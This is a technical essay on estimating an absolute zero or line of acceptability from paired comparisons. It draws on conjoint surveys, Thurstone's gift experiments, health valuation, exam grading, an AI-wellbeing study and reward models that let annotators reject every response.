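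Schlereth and Skiera argue that separation prevents context effects. Another possible explanation for the drop in uniform answers is that people who answer a run of purchase questions start to compare the products with one another and spread out their answers, as Lattery suspected of people who saw ten attributes on one screen. The answers would then look more informative without being more accurate.

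Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns another version, which is both separated and adaptive. It estimates each person's order of preference from their forced choices, then asks about products from across that order, with more questions where the answer is least certain. It needs half as many purchase questions. When predicting how basketball ticket sales would divide among four price categories, it had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.095 for ordinary dual response and 0.099 for single response.

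In the video experiment, Schlereth and Skiera compared the predicted share of paying customers with the share who said they had paid for such videos before:

| Design | Predicted to pay | Said they had paid |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 41% | 67% |
| Dual response | 30% | 68% |
| Separated and adaptive | 63% | 69% |

Ordinary dual response was much too strict here. The best design differed from it in two respects, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much of the improvement came from separation. The tablet experiment did include a version that was separated but not adaptive, and it tied with the adaptive one for the best predictive validity.

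In *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers (2016) surveyed 2,679 music consumers before the launch of a streaming service and contacted them again five months after the launch. Dual response had predicted who would adopt the service more accurately than single response had. But hypothetical anchor questions were too lenient in the PlayStation experiment, and dual response was too strict in the video experiment, so a developer can't apply a standard correction. The manual for Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* advises analysts to use the share of "none" for relative comparisons, such as between groups, and not as an absolute figure.

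A simulation by Schlereth and Skiera bears more directly on lesser-evil responses. It measured how well each design recovered the constant that determines whether people buy at all. When people declined about half the time, the error was 0.58 for dual response and 0.70 for a typical adaptive version. When they declined about a tenth of the time, dual response did worse, with an error of 0.89 against 0.73. Dual response has people judge whether each winner is good enough, so if nearly all winners are, their answers give little information about where the line is. It works best when many winners are unacceptable, which is when a developer most needs to find lesser-evil responses.

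### Pick the better one, then say whether it could be sent

The equivalent annotation task adds one question to an ordinary comparison. After picking the better of two responses, the annotator says whether it could be sent to the user as it stands. A "no" marks the response as only the lesser evil before it enters the training data as "chosen", and the comparison itself is still kept.

The answers don't establish whether the losing response is acceptable. If the annotator says "yes" to the winner, the loser may or may not be acceptable. If the annotator says "no", the loser is probably unacceptable too, but only if the annotator used the same criteria for both questions. Asking whether both, one or neither could be sent would settle this in principle, though the annotator would still be judging each response next to the other.

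If the developer can collect a second extra answer per pair, it seems better to ask about acceptability first. The annotator would read one response alone and say whether it could be sent, do the same for the other, and then compare them. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, found that people who decide whether to buy before deciding what to buy judge each option more on its own merits. Annotators would also have no pick to defend when judging acceptability. The first response could still set the standard for the second, so the developer should randomise which comes first.

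A drawback of this order is that annotators who have just accepted one response and rejected the other may simply pick the accepted one without weighing the two again. The loss is small for such pairs, and annotators still have to compare the responses when they have accepted both or rejected both.

In the separated design, annotators would answer the acceptability questions in a later session, seeing responses to many prompts in random order. This would further weaken the influence of the rival response, but annotators would have to read the responses a second time, and strings of bad responses could still shift their standards.

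A developer can measure how much the set influences acceptance before paying for any of these designs. One group of annotators would judge the tweezers answer alone, and another would judge it immediately after preferring it to the shaking answer. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30% with the conventional 80% power would take about 290 annotators per group, or the same number of judgments spread over many similar pairs. If acceptance rises after a comparison, the developer should set the line from responses that annotators judged alone.

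## Zero points inferred from combinations, gambles and reference items

A constant added to every score cancels out when one item is compared with another. It may not cancel when two items are compared with one, because it counts twice on one side and once on the other. In the early 1950s, Thurstone used this fact to look for a zero point without asking anyone whether anything was good.

Thurstone wanted a zero point in order to study purchases. He treated the utility of a purchase as the utility of the object, which is presumably positive, plus the utility of paying its price, which is negative. These signs are meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary origin.

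### Combinations

Thurstone asked several hundred people which of various objects they would rather receive as a birthday present, and whether they would prefer gifts A and B together or gift C alone. He and Lyle Jones published the method in 1957. Asking people to choose between A and nothing would have been simpler, but nearly everyone accepts a free gift, and a Thurstonian model can't estimate a distance when everyone gives the same answer.

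Let m be an item's score from the comparisons, with an arbitrary origin, and v its value counted from receiving nothing. The two differ by an unknown constant c, so v = m + c for every gift and also for the pair AB, which took part in the comparisons like any other item. If values add, v(AB) = v(A) + v(B), which means

m(AB) + c = m(A) + c + m(B) + c

c = m(AB) − m(A) − m(B)

Suppose people prefer C to A 73% of the time and C to B 82% of the time, but prefer A and B together to C 62% of the time. With C's score set to 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives A about −1, B about −1.5 and the pair about 0.5. The constant is then 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.

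| Gift | Score with C at 0 | Value counted from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 3.0 |
| A and B together | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Only this constant makes the last value equal the sum of the first two. The equation also implies that v(B) = m(AB) − m(A), so a gift's value is the amount it adds to another gift. If people liked A and B together less than A alone, B would have a negative value.

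The zero is less precise than the scores of A, B and the pair because it combines the errors of all three. With 100 judgments per comparison, those scores have standard errors of 0.21 to 0.26, while the constant c has a standard error of 0.40. Using more pairs helps, since four gifts form six pairs and each pair gives its own estimate of c. If these estimates differ by more than chance allows, the values of the gifts don't simply add.

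Thurstone expected the gifts' values to add well enough when people choose among only four or five objects, since diminishing returns would hardly show. Gifts that overlap, such as two pens, would be an exception. If A and B together were worth 3.0 instead of 3.5, the constant would come out as 2.5. This would shift the zero for the whole scale and lower the estimated value of every gift by half a point, including C, which doesn't overlap with anything.

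### Gambles

Another way to find the zero point is to offer people a chance of receiving a gift. In expected utility theory, people value a lottery by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If receiving nothing has a value of zero, a lottery that gives gift A with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth p · v(A), where v(A) is the value of A.

Ordinary comparisons have already shown that C is worth 1 more than A. Suppose people are also indifferent between a 90% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. Then

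0.9 · v(A) = 0.6 · v(C)

v(C) − v(A) = 1

and the solution is v(A) = 2 and v(C) = 3. If the values were 5 and 6, ordinary comparisons between A and C would look the same, but the lotteries would be worth 4.5 and 3.6, and people would prefer the chance of A.

Two lotteries decided by a fair coin can also reproduce Thurstone's equation. One lottery gives A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives C on heads and nothing on tails. Choosing between them means comparing v(A) + v(B) with v(C), as before, but nobody receives both A and B, so it doesn't matter whether they overlap. The method assumes instead that people weigh the outcomes by their probabilities. People often give small probabilities too much weight, which is a reason to prefer a coin toss to a 1% chance.

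Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to measure four birthday gifts against receiving nothing. An earlier experiment had scaled the same gifts using single gifts and pairs of gifts. The two methods gave the same origin and the same unit.

This agreement is good evidence because the methods would go wrong for different reasons. Overlap between gifts would distort only the combinations, and misjudged probabilities would distort only the coin toss. But the test used only four gifts, and people presumably welcomed all of them, so the result doesn't show that either method can find the zero point in a set where some items are better than nothing and others are worse.

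### Reference items

A researcher can also add an item to the comparisons whose position relative to the line is already known. Health economists use being dead for this purpose. They want to value states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, so that they can multiply the value of a state by the years spent in it. Two years at 0.5 then count as much as one year in full health. If people compare health states with one another and also with being dead, the scores m can be converted with

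value of state h = (m(h) − m(dead)) / (m(full health) − m(dead))

Suppose full health scores 4, a moderate illness 2.5, being dead 1 and a severe illness 0.2. The moderate illness then has a value of 0.5 and the severe one a value of −0.27, which makes it worse than being dead.

The main difficulty is that some people would choose any life over death. Their answers show that they reject the trade-off, but don't measure how far above death they place each state. With the scores above, 31% of people would prefer the severe illness to being dead. If a third of the sample always chose life and the rest answered as before, that share would rise to 54%. A Bradley-Terry model would then put the severe illness 0.16 above being dead instead of 0.8 below it, and its value would rise to 0.05. A minority who always choose life can therefore produce a positive value for a state that most of the others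 consider worse than death.

The reference item also has to represent the right zero point. Surveys often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. To measure the benefit of extending a life on that scale, economists need the neutral point, at which living is neither better nor worse than not existing. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists estimates of this point, including one from 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK. An extra year at a rating of 5 is worth five points if the neutral point is 0, three if it is 2 and nothing if it is 5. Someone whose bad feelings outweigh the good ones may still want to go on living, so the point at which life feels neutral can differ from the point at which it becomes worth living.

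Examiners have more convenient reference items in scripts whose grades are already known. If an earlier panel placed a script exactly on the pass mark and examiners prefer a new script to it in 62% of comparisons, the new script lies 0.5 above the pass mark. Examiners only have to decide which of two scripts is better, not whether either deserves to pass. Using several reference scripts is safer than using one, because the new script's position then doesn't depend on a single examinee's strengths and weaknesses.

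But the reference scripts usually come from an earlier examination with different questions, so examiners may have to compare a good answer to an easy question with a mediocre answer to a hard one. Suppose this year's questions are easier and examiners don't fully allow for it, so that every new script looks 0.5 better than it should. A script that belongs 0.5 below the pass mark will then win half its comparisons with the borderline script and appear to be exactly at the pass mark. The ranking of the new scripts would still be correct, so examiners couldn't detect the error from it.

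### A zero point for what language models prefer

*AI Wellbeing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, Center for AI Safety, 2026) looks for a zero point in comparisons made by language models. It examines what models treat as good or bad for them, without assuming that the models are conscious. The models compare conversations they have had, not the quality of their responses, but the statistical problem is the same because a model that prefers one conversation to another might like both or dislike both.

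According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), the researchers placed two transcripts in the model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both conversations, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They collected answers from 56 models, including comparisons of images and audio clips, and fitted Thurstonian models to these judgments.

The Center for AI Safety publishes average scores for 18 kinds of conversation. Eight are above the zero point, from 2.30 for positive personal reflection to 0.13 for legal and compliance tasks, and ten are below it, from −0.04 for nonsensical input to −1.63 for attempts to bypass the model's safety training ("jailbreaking"). The results page marks the zero point but has no explanation of how the researchers located it. Williams reports that they used a technique for finding an absolute zero and also had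 models compare bundles of experiences.

Thurstone's method requires bundles. Williams mentions them only as evidence that the models' preferences have magnitudes as well as an order, which is a weaker property than having a zero. Differences in degrees Celsius are meaningful, for example, but 0 °C is not an absence of heat. Using bundles to determine the zero would require assuming that a violent threat is as bad for a model after a pleasant conversation as it is on its own.

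The zero point's exact location matters because many kinds of conversation score close to zero. If the true zero point were 0.4 lower, half of the ten negative categories would become positive, including tedious tasks (−0.33) and writing bad news (−0.12). If it were 0.6 higher, formatting data (0.50) would become negative. Neither change would affect the finding that models prefer tedious tasks to jailbreaking attempts, but both would change the Center's AI Wellbeing Index, which counts the share of interactions that aren't confidently negative.

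The researchers did find agreement between different measures. They asked models to rate single experiences from 1 ("very unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"), and across 42 models these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from comparisons. The agreement was closer in more capable models. When models could end a conversation, they were more likely to end those with low scores, although this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. A linear readout of 12 models' internal activity predicted their preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the Thurstonian model fitted directly to the preferences.

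These results support the order of the experiences and perhaps their spacing, but they don't test the zero point. A correlation stays the same if every score rises by 1, and the accuracy of predicted preferences depends only on differences between scores. The ratings could test the zero point, because 4 on that scale means "neither happy nor unhappy", so experiences that a model rates 4 should have scores near zero. Another possible test is whether decisions to end a conversation become common just below zero, though a model might have good reasons to continue a slightly unpleasant one.

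Critics question whether the scale measures wellbeing. Williams argues that the answers could reflect preferences, value judgments or role-play rather than anything that works like pleasure and pain. For example, a model may have learned which requests are inappropriate, and this could lead it both to call a conversation sad and to end it. The zero point might then separate appropriate from inappropriate requests, which would make it closer to a line of acceptability, but for requests rather than responses.

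Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dismiss AI welfare as "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to how things really are. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) responds to their scepticism about measurement with three tests: several measures should agree, the supposed state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model fine-tuned to shift its welfare should differ from the original given the same conversation history. A state could pass all three tests even if its zero point were unknown.

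A measured preference may depend as much on the method of measurement as on the model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) aims to measure what share of a reported preference comes from the pairing of a model with a particular instrument, and cites earlier work in which a model's description of itself didn't match its choices. The obvious way to check the zero point is to compare methods, as Shuford and colleagues did with the birthday gifts. If bundles, lotteries and the midpoint of the rating scale all gave the same zero, it would be much harder to dismiss as a product of one method.

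### Applying these methods to responses

The values of two answers to the same question don't add the way the values of two gifts do. Suppose an annotator compares single answers with pairs of answers that a parent would receive together. Being told twice to take the child to a doctor is hardly better than being told once, so m(AB) about equals m(A), and the formula gives the second answer a value close to zero although it is excellent advice. Being told both to leave the playdough alone and to pull it out with tweezers may be worse than either answer alone, because the parent has to guess which one to believe. The zero point would change from pair to pair because it would depend on how the two answers interact.

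Giving the answers to different parents avoids this problem. An annotator could choose between a chatbot that gives half of all parents answer A and the other half answer B, and one that gives half of them answer C and the other half no answer. This has the same structure as the coin toss, and it suits language models unusually well because a policy is a lottery over responses. But the question is demanding, because the annotator has to weigh a torn eardrum in half the cases against whatever parents do when they receive no answer. People who answer quickly may consider only the worst outcome.

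The lottery may also be unnecessary. Thurstone needed an indirect method because everyone prefers a gift to nothing, but many people would prefer no answer to a dangerous one. Annotators could therefore compare each bad response directly with "no answer", and how much they disagreed would show how far apart the two are. Lotteries or combinations would be useful mainly for prompts where every response is easily better than no answer, and developers have less need for a line of acceptability on those prompts.

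Either way, the developer has to decide what "no answer" means. It could be an error message, a refusal or a referral to a person. Suppose these score 0, 0.3 and 3 on one comparison scale for the playdough question, and a harmless but incomplete answer scores 1. The incomplete answer is better than an error message or a refusal but much worse than a referral to a doctor. The referral is the best available response here, so if it is the zero, no other answer is likely to be positive. For a question about a laundry stain, a referral to a dry cleaner might score below a mediocre answer, so using it as the zero would set a very low bar. Some of this variation is desirable, because the bar for a chatbot's answer should be higher where a person could easily do the job well. But a developer who chooses "refusal" as the zero for every prompt should expect the zero to mean different things on different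 prompts.

Even a well-defined "no answer" marks where a response becomes better than nothing, which may not be the acceptability line. A vague answer that leads a parent to see a doctor a day late may be better than silence but still not good enough to send.

A borderline reference response avoids this problem because it represents the line of acceptability. For the playdough question, the reference might tell the parent to take the child to a doctor but omit the warning against trying to remove the playdough first. If the tweezers answer beats the shaking answer 75% of the time but loses to the reference 95% of the time, it scores −2.94 and the shaking answer scores −4.04. The tweezers answer scores higher because it would cause a smaller injury, but its negative score means it is unacceptable. Annotators only compare responses, so those who approve of things easily can't raise the scores.

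Judges' habits can still affect the choice of the reference, because choosing it requires direct acceptability judgments. Qualified judges would read responses one at a time and apply a written standard, and a response they accept about half the time could serve as the reference. With 25 judgments of the reference, the standard error of its position relative to the line is about 0.4 Bradley-Terry units, if judges are as consistent when accepting or rejecting responses as when comparing them. A response that beats the reference 60% of the time is about 0.4 above it, so it could easily be below the line. A second reference with as many judgments would reduce the error to about 0.28.

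An acceptance rate of 50% is not enough to show that a response is near the line of acceptability, because it can also come from judges who are firmly divided. Such a response is a poor reference, since the judges will probably disagree in the same way about other responses. Asking the same judges again a few weeks later would help to tell the two cases apart, because they will almost always repeat their verdicts if they are divided and often change them if the response is near their own line.

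The reference should also resemble the responses it is compared with. If the reference is a curt instruction to see a doctor, annotators may prefer a dangerous answer because it is warmer and more detailed, which would place that answer above the line. A reference of similar length and tone makes this less likely. So does using several references that are borderline for different reasons, such as one that omits a warning and one that overstates its certainty. Annotators shouldn't know which response is the reference, or they may judge whether the other response is acceptable by their own standards instead of comparing the two.

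Each prompt needs its own references unless annotators can compare responses to different prompts. Examiners make similar comparisons between scripts from different years, but history papers from consecutive years have more in common than a question about a child's ear and one about laundry. Two references per prompt, with 25 judgments each, would require 50,000 judgments for 1,000 prompts, not counting those spent on candidates that turned out not to be borderline. Asking directly about each of four responses per prompt would take 4,000.

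Collecting that many human judgments makes sense only when a developer uses the same prompt many times. If reinforcement learning returns to a prompt 30 times and samples 16 responses each time, an AI judge could compare all 480 with the two references, which would require about one human judgment for every ten responses. This arrangement also suits AI judges, which in Landesberg's test chose between two responses much better by comparing them than by scoring each one. However, the responses change during training. Eventually most of them may beat the references easily or fail in ways that neither reference represents, and the developer would have to find new borderline responses from the current policy.

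## Reward models trained with an option to reject every response

Some preference datasets already let people reject both responses, so they contain an anchor that needs no reference responses. Researchers have often discarded these rejections or counted them as ties.

### Rejections in existing data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia built by having three to five annotators compare each pair of responses. Annotators could pick either response as better by a small, medium or large margin, or choose "Neither response is valid". They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

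The instructions reserved "neither" for pairs so bad that looking for a winner would be pointless, which is a lower standard than acceptability. A torn eardrum is clearly better than brain damage, so an annotator who followed the instructions could still have chosen the tweezers answer.

Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" answers before training. These exclusions and the tasks that annotators skipped left fewer than 10% of the pairs with under three usable annotations, which suggests that rejections were uncommon. For the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 pairs, the researchers removed any pair in which even one annotator had rejected both responses. If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of rejecting both, this rule would remove 27% of the pairs with three annotators and 41% of those with five.

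Removing these pairs keeps some bad responses from being labelled "chosen" just because the alternative was worse. But the reward model will still have to score bad responses during reinforcement learning, and it will have been trained on fewer of them.

Nvidia's researchers had another possible anchor because annotators also rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons. It reached 93.7% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better response the higher score, compared with 92.7% for a model trained only on comparisons. The ratings gave the model a meaningful scale to start from, but nothing in the comparison loss prevents that scale from shifting, and RewardBench can't show whether it has shifted.

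Public comparison sites collect many more rejections. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a site that replaces the ordinary tie with "both good" and "both bad", so every vote without a winner gives information about absolute quality.

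Researchers can lose that information when they analyse the votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from similar votes, counts a rejection as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a rejection as 0, the same as a loss, so anyone who read the codes as comparisons would credit the other model with a win.

An exception is a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), in which Gostev used the share of "both bad" votes as a dissatisfaction rate. Gostev counted only contests between the top 25 models, so that pairs of weak models wouldn't dominate the result. The rate measures how often good models disappoint people, but it doesn't identify which responses a developer should keep out of training.

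Developers can also replace a bad preferred response with a better one. In the human preference data described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the accepted answer in 91% of 5,386 pairs. If the experts write well, this removes most cases where the accepted answer is only the less bad of two bad ones. However, it doesn't give the reward scale a fixed zero point, and a reward model trained on these pairs might learn to recognise expert prose instead of good advice.

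### Giving rejection a score of zero

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, from October 2025, Hyung Gyu Rho and Sian Lee model rejection as a choice. An annotator sees several responses to a prompt x and either picks one or rejects them all. Each response y has a quality q(x, y), and rejecting everything has a value C(x), the annotators' threshold for that prompt. All of these values are subject to random error, and the annotator chooses the option whose value comes out highest.

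If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the usual assumption behind logit models, the choices depend only on how far each response lies above or below the threshold. Rho and Lee therefore define the score as

R(x, y) = q(x, y) − C(x)

This gives rejection a score of zero. The choice probabilities are the ones market researchers use when "none of these" is an option. Each response's chance of being picked is proportional to e^R(x, y), and the chance of rejecting everything is proportional to e^0, or 1. The reward model learns R directly without estimating C(x). The threshold can still differ between prompts, since people may demand more from a factual answer than from a poem. A positive score means a response is above the line for its own prompt, so zero is the cutoff for every prompt.

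Suppose the tweezers answer scores −1 and the shaking answer −2, while two good answers to another question score 2 and 1:

| Scores | Pick the better | Pick the worse | Reject both | Better one's share if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

A forced comparison can't distinguish the two pairs, but the rejection rates are very different. The reward model learns from them through the loss

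loss = log(1 + Σ e^R(x, yⱼ)) − R(x, picked response)

where the last term is zero if the annotator rejects everything. A rejection produces a loss of 2.41 when the scores are 2 and 1, but only 0.41 when they are −1 and −2. Training reduces the loss by lowering both scores, and it pushes each one down in proportion to the probability that annotators would pick that response. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss always pushes one score up exactly as hard as it pushes the other down, so it gives no reason to move the pair as a whole.

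As with any single "none" option, the two thirds of annotators who reject both answers in the first row don't say which is worse.

### Best-of-N selection

Rho and Lee use their reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. An ordinary reward model always picks a response, even if all N are dangerous. A model with an acceptability line at zero could instead reject all N if they all score below zero, and the system could refer the prompt to a person.

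The line doesn't by itself make best-of-N sampling safe, because generating more responses gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every response to a prompt is bad and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of bad responses above zero. It will approve a single response 5% of the time, but the best of 32 about 81% of the time. With enough samples, a good response may appear and score highest, but this could take a very large N on a hard prompt. If only 1% of responses are acceptable, 32 samples include an acceptable one only about 28% of the time.

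To test this, Rho and Lee trained Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. They gave it the openings of negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each. A separate sentiment model scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and scores above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, Rho and Lee gave rejecting both continuations a score of zero, added random errors to all three scores, and picked the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

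With best-of-N selection, the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected reviews improved. To counter this, Rho and Lee raise the cutoff as N grows. They calibrate the cutoff on hard prompts, which they find by generating 150 responses to each of 500 prompts. A prompt counts as hard if the reward model approves significantly fewer than 5% of its responses, which in practice means at most one of the 150.

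Let F(r) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score r or less. The best of N responses then scores r or less with probability F(r)^N, so the cutoff τ is the value that satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

This makes the best of N responses as likely to pass the cutoff τ as a single response is to pass zero. If 99% of responses to hard prompts score below zero, the cutoff for 32 samples must exceed 99.97% of scores. In the experiment, the cutoff was 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

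The system first generates 16 reviews and returns the best one if it scores above 0.60. Otherwise, it generates 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.75. If none does, it can decline to answer. Rho and Lee compare this with two methods that keep the cutoff at zero. (They describe 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.)

| | Best of 32, cutoff at zero | Two batches of 16, cutoff at zero | Two batches of 16, calibrated cutoffs |
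|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, approved | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, turned away | 177 | 192 | 336 |
| Acceptable, approved | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable, turned away | 74 | 73 | 548 |

The calibrated cutoffs reduced wrong approvals by 70%, while the mean quality of the selected reviews fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. However, the system rejected an additional 474 acceptable reviews to avoid 147 unacceptable ones, or about three for each, a loss that the small drop in mean quality doesn't show. This is probably not a good trade for film reviews, but it might be for medical questions if a clinician could answer the ones the system declines.

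The improvement also came from raising the cutoff, not from the learned zero. With the cutoff at zero, the reward model approved 54% of the unacceptable reviews. About 81% of the reviews selected from 32 samples were already acceptable, and rejecting those that scored below zero raised this share only to 88%. The cutoff at zero was useful mainly for speed. Letting the system stop after the first 16 reviews reduced the average time from 7.98 seconds to 6.16.

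### How much the simulation can show

The simulated annotators made their choices according to exactly the model that Rho and Lee then fitted to those choices. The experiment therefore shows that a small network can learn something about the line of acceptability when the model is correct, but not that the model describes people. Real annotators may compare answers by one criterion and reject them by another, which a single score can't represent.

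The simulated choices were also very noisy, because the random errors were large compared with the quality scale, which ran from −1 to 1. Annotators shown two of the worst possible reviews would still pick one 42% of the time, and annotators shown two of the best would reject both 16% of the time. This noise may partly explain why the learned zero worked so poorly. More careful annotators, or several for each pair, might give better results.

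Rejection had the same value for every prompt in the simulation, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model can learn a different threshold for each one. That ability matters most for language models, because comparing responses to the same prompt can't put the scores of different prompts on a common scale. Rho and Lee also didn't test an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with a calibrated cutoff, so we can't tell how much the option to reject contributed. When all the prompts ask for the same kind of text and share one threshold, such a model might have done about as well.

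The calibration can also miss some of the reward model's errors, because it identifies hard prompts by counting how many responses the model scores above zero. If the model overrates a whole class of bad advice, many responses to the affected prompts will score above zero, and the calibration will leave those prompts out.

Nobody trained a policy on the scores, and giving rejection a score of zero might not affect such training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if every sampled response is an answer, subtracting the same threshold from all their rewards has no effect, because the algorithm then centres the rewards.

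### A pick is weak evidence of acceptability

Annotators in this design can reject every response, so picking one suggests that they found it acceptable. When Rho and Lee describe how to evaluate a reward model on annotators' choices, they count picked responses as acceptable and all the responses in a rejected set as unacceptable. They acknowledge that one person's choice is only a noisy substitute for the judgment of annotators in general.

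The noise is worse in larger sets. If every response scores −1, the model makes these predictions:

| Responses in the set | Annotators who pick one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 79% |

An annotator is more likely to pick a response from a set of ten than to accept one shown alone, even if none of the ten is better. Each response gives the annotator another chance to form a mistakenly good impression, and one such impression is enough for a pick. Rejecting a large set is much stronger evidence than rejecting a single response, because the annotator has to form a bad impression of every response. If ten responses all scored 1, annotators would reject the set only 4% of the time.

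Real annotators may not become this much more accepting as the set grows, because *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that a logit model can't correctly predict choices from new sets when the options' utilities are correlated. (Rho and Lee call independence a tolerable approximation.)

Small sets have the same problem. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset score −1 and −2 and the other half score 2 and 1. Annotators pick a response from 33% of the bad pairs and 91% of the good ones, so about 27% of picked responses lie below the line. The fitted score is better evidence than the pick, because it draws on other annotators' rejections and on similar responses. If one annotator picked the tweezers answer and nine rejected both answers, the developer should treat the tweezers answer as unacceptable.

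### Keeping the rejections in proportion

Machine-learning developers often rebalance a dataset when one kind of label is much more common than the others. Doing so here would move the acceptability line. Rho and Lee take a formula for the error from Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, who studied this kind of sampling in 1977. If Q is the original share of a choice and H is its share after rebalancing, every score changes by

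log(H(pick) / Q(pick)) − log(H(reject) / Q(reject))

Suppose annotators reject two thirds of all pairs, and the developer removes enough rejected pairs to lower that share to one third. The share of picks doubles and the share of rejections halves, so every score rises by log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. The tweezers answer, with a true score of −1, would now score 0.39 and appear acceptable. Its lead over the shaking answer would stay the same, so testing the reward model's rankings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

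HelpSteer removes every rejected pair, which is the extreme case. As H(reject) approaches zero, the error grows without limit and the data no longer determine an origin.

A developer can still choose which prompts to include, for example by collecting more medical questions. The error arises from selecting pairs according to the annotators' answers, which a developer can do unintentionally through common cleaning steps. If annotators disagree more about whether to reject bad pairs than about whether to accept good ones, removing pairs with high disagreement will shift the line. A developer who has recorded the original shares can correct for simple rebalancing, in this case by subtracting 1.39 from every score.

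Rho and Lee suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the policy needs more supervised fine-tuning on good examples. That makes sense for the playdough question, where more comparisons among dangerous answers would add little. Rho and Lee consider an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sufficient if annotators almost never reject anything. This is riskier, because a policy that is usually good can still give a few dangerous answers, and an ordinary model has no line of acceptability for rejecting them.

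### Evidence from human votes

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human annotators. The closest work came earlier, when Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, fitted almost the same model to as many as 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes. They imagine a fictitious "bad" model with a score of zero and add it to Rao and Kupper's model of ties. With u for a language model's score on a given prompt and θ for people's readiness to declare ties,

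P(A wins) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + θ · e^u(B) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The remaining votes are ties. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas match Rho and Lee's for two responses. In this version, even ties carry some information about absolute quality. When θ is 1.5, two responses with scores of 2 and 1 tie in 13% of votes, while two with scores of −1 and −2 tie in only 2%.

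Frick and colleagues' system reads a prompt and predicts how well each of 130 language models would answer it, without seeing any answers. They used the predictions to send each prompt to the most promising of 34 models, and in January 2025 the best version of this router reached first place on Chatbot Arena, with a rating of 1,389 against 1,364 for the best single model. This is good evidence that the system orders models well, but the router didn't use the zero point, because adding a constant to every model's score for a prompt wouldn't change which model the router picks.

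The predictions could still help a developer find lesser-evil responses. If every available model scores far below zero on a prompt, both answers in most pairs will probably be unacceptable. The developer could send such prompts to experts and use ordinary comparisons for the rest.

Arena's votes also provide a limited test of the assumption that rejection works like an option with its own score. If the assumption holds, rising standards should lower every response's score by the same amount relative to zero. Rejections should then become more common, but the better response's share of the remaining votes should stay the same. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in votes on pairs of unchanged models. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes with a winner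 showed no trend. This is consistent with the assumption, although an average over many pairs can hide changes in individual ones.

The same result suggests that the line of acceptability does not stay fixed. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024. Rejections became more common for all 14 pairs, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, even though the earlier and later votes were only about five months apart on average. With two equally good responses, Rho and Lee's model would need both scores to fall from 1.00 to 0.50 to produce this change, so a response slightly above the line in 2023 would have been below it in 2024.

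Chen and colleagues think rejections increased because people's standards rose as AI models improved, though they can't tell from their data whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws. Harder prompts don't seem to be the main cause. The increase was nearly as large after adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and it also appeared for easy prompts in English. An influx of stricter visitors doesn't fully explain it either, because rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, the best available stand-in for a person. New visitors were also stricter from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been.

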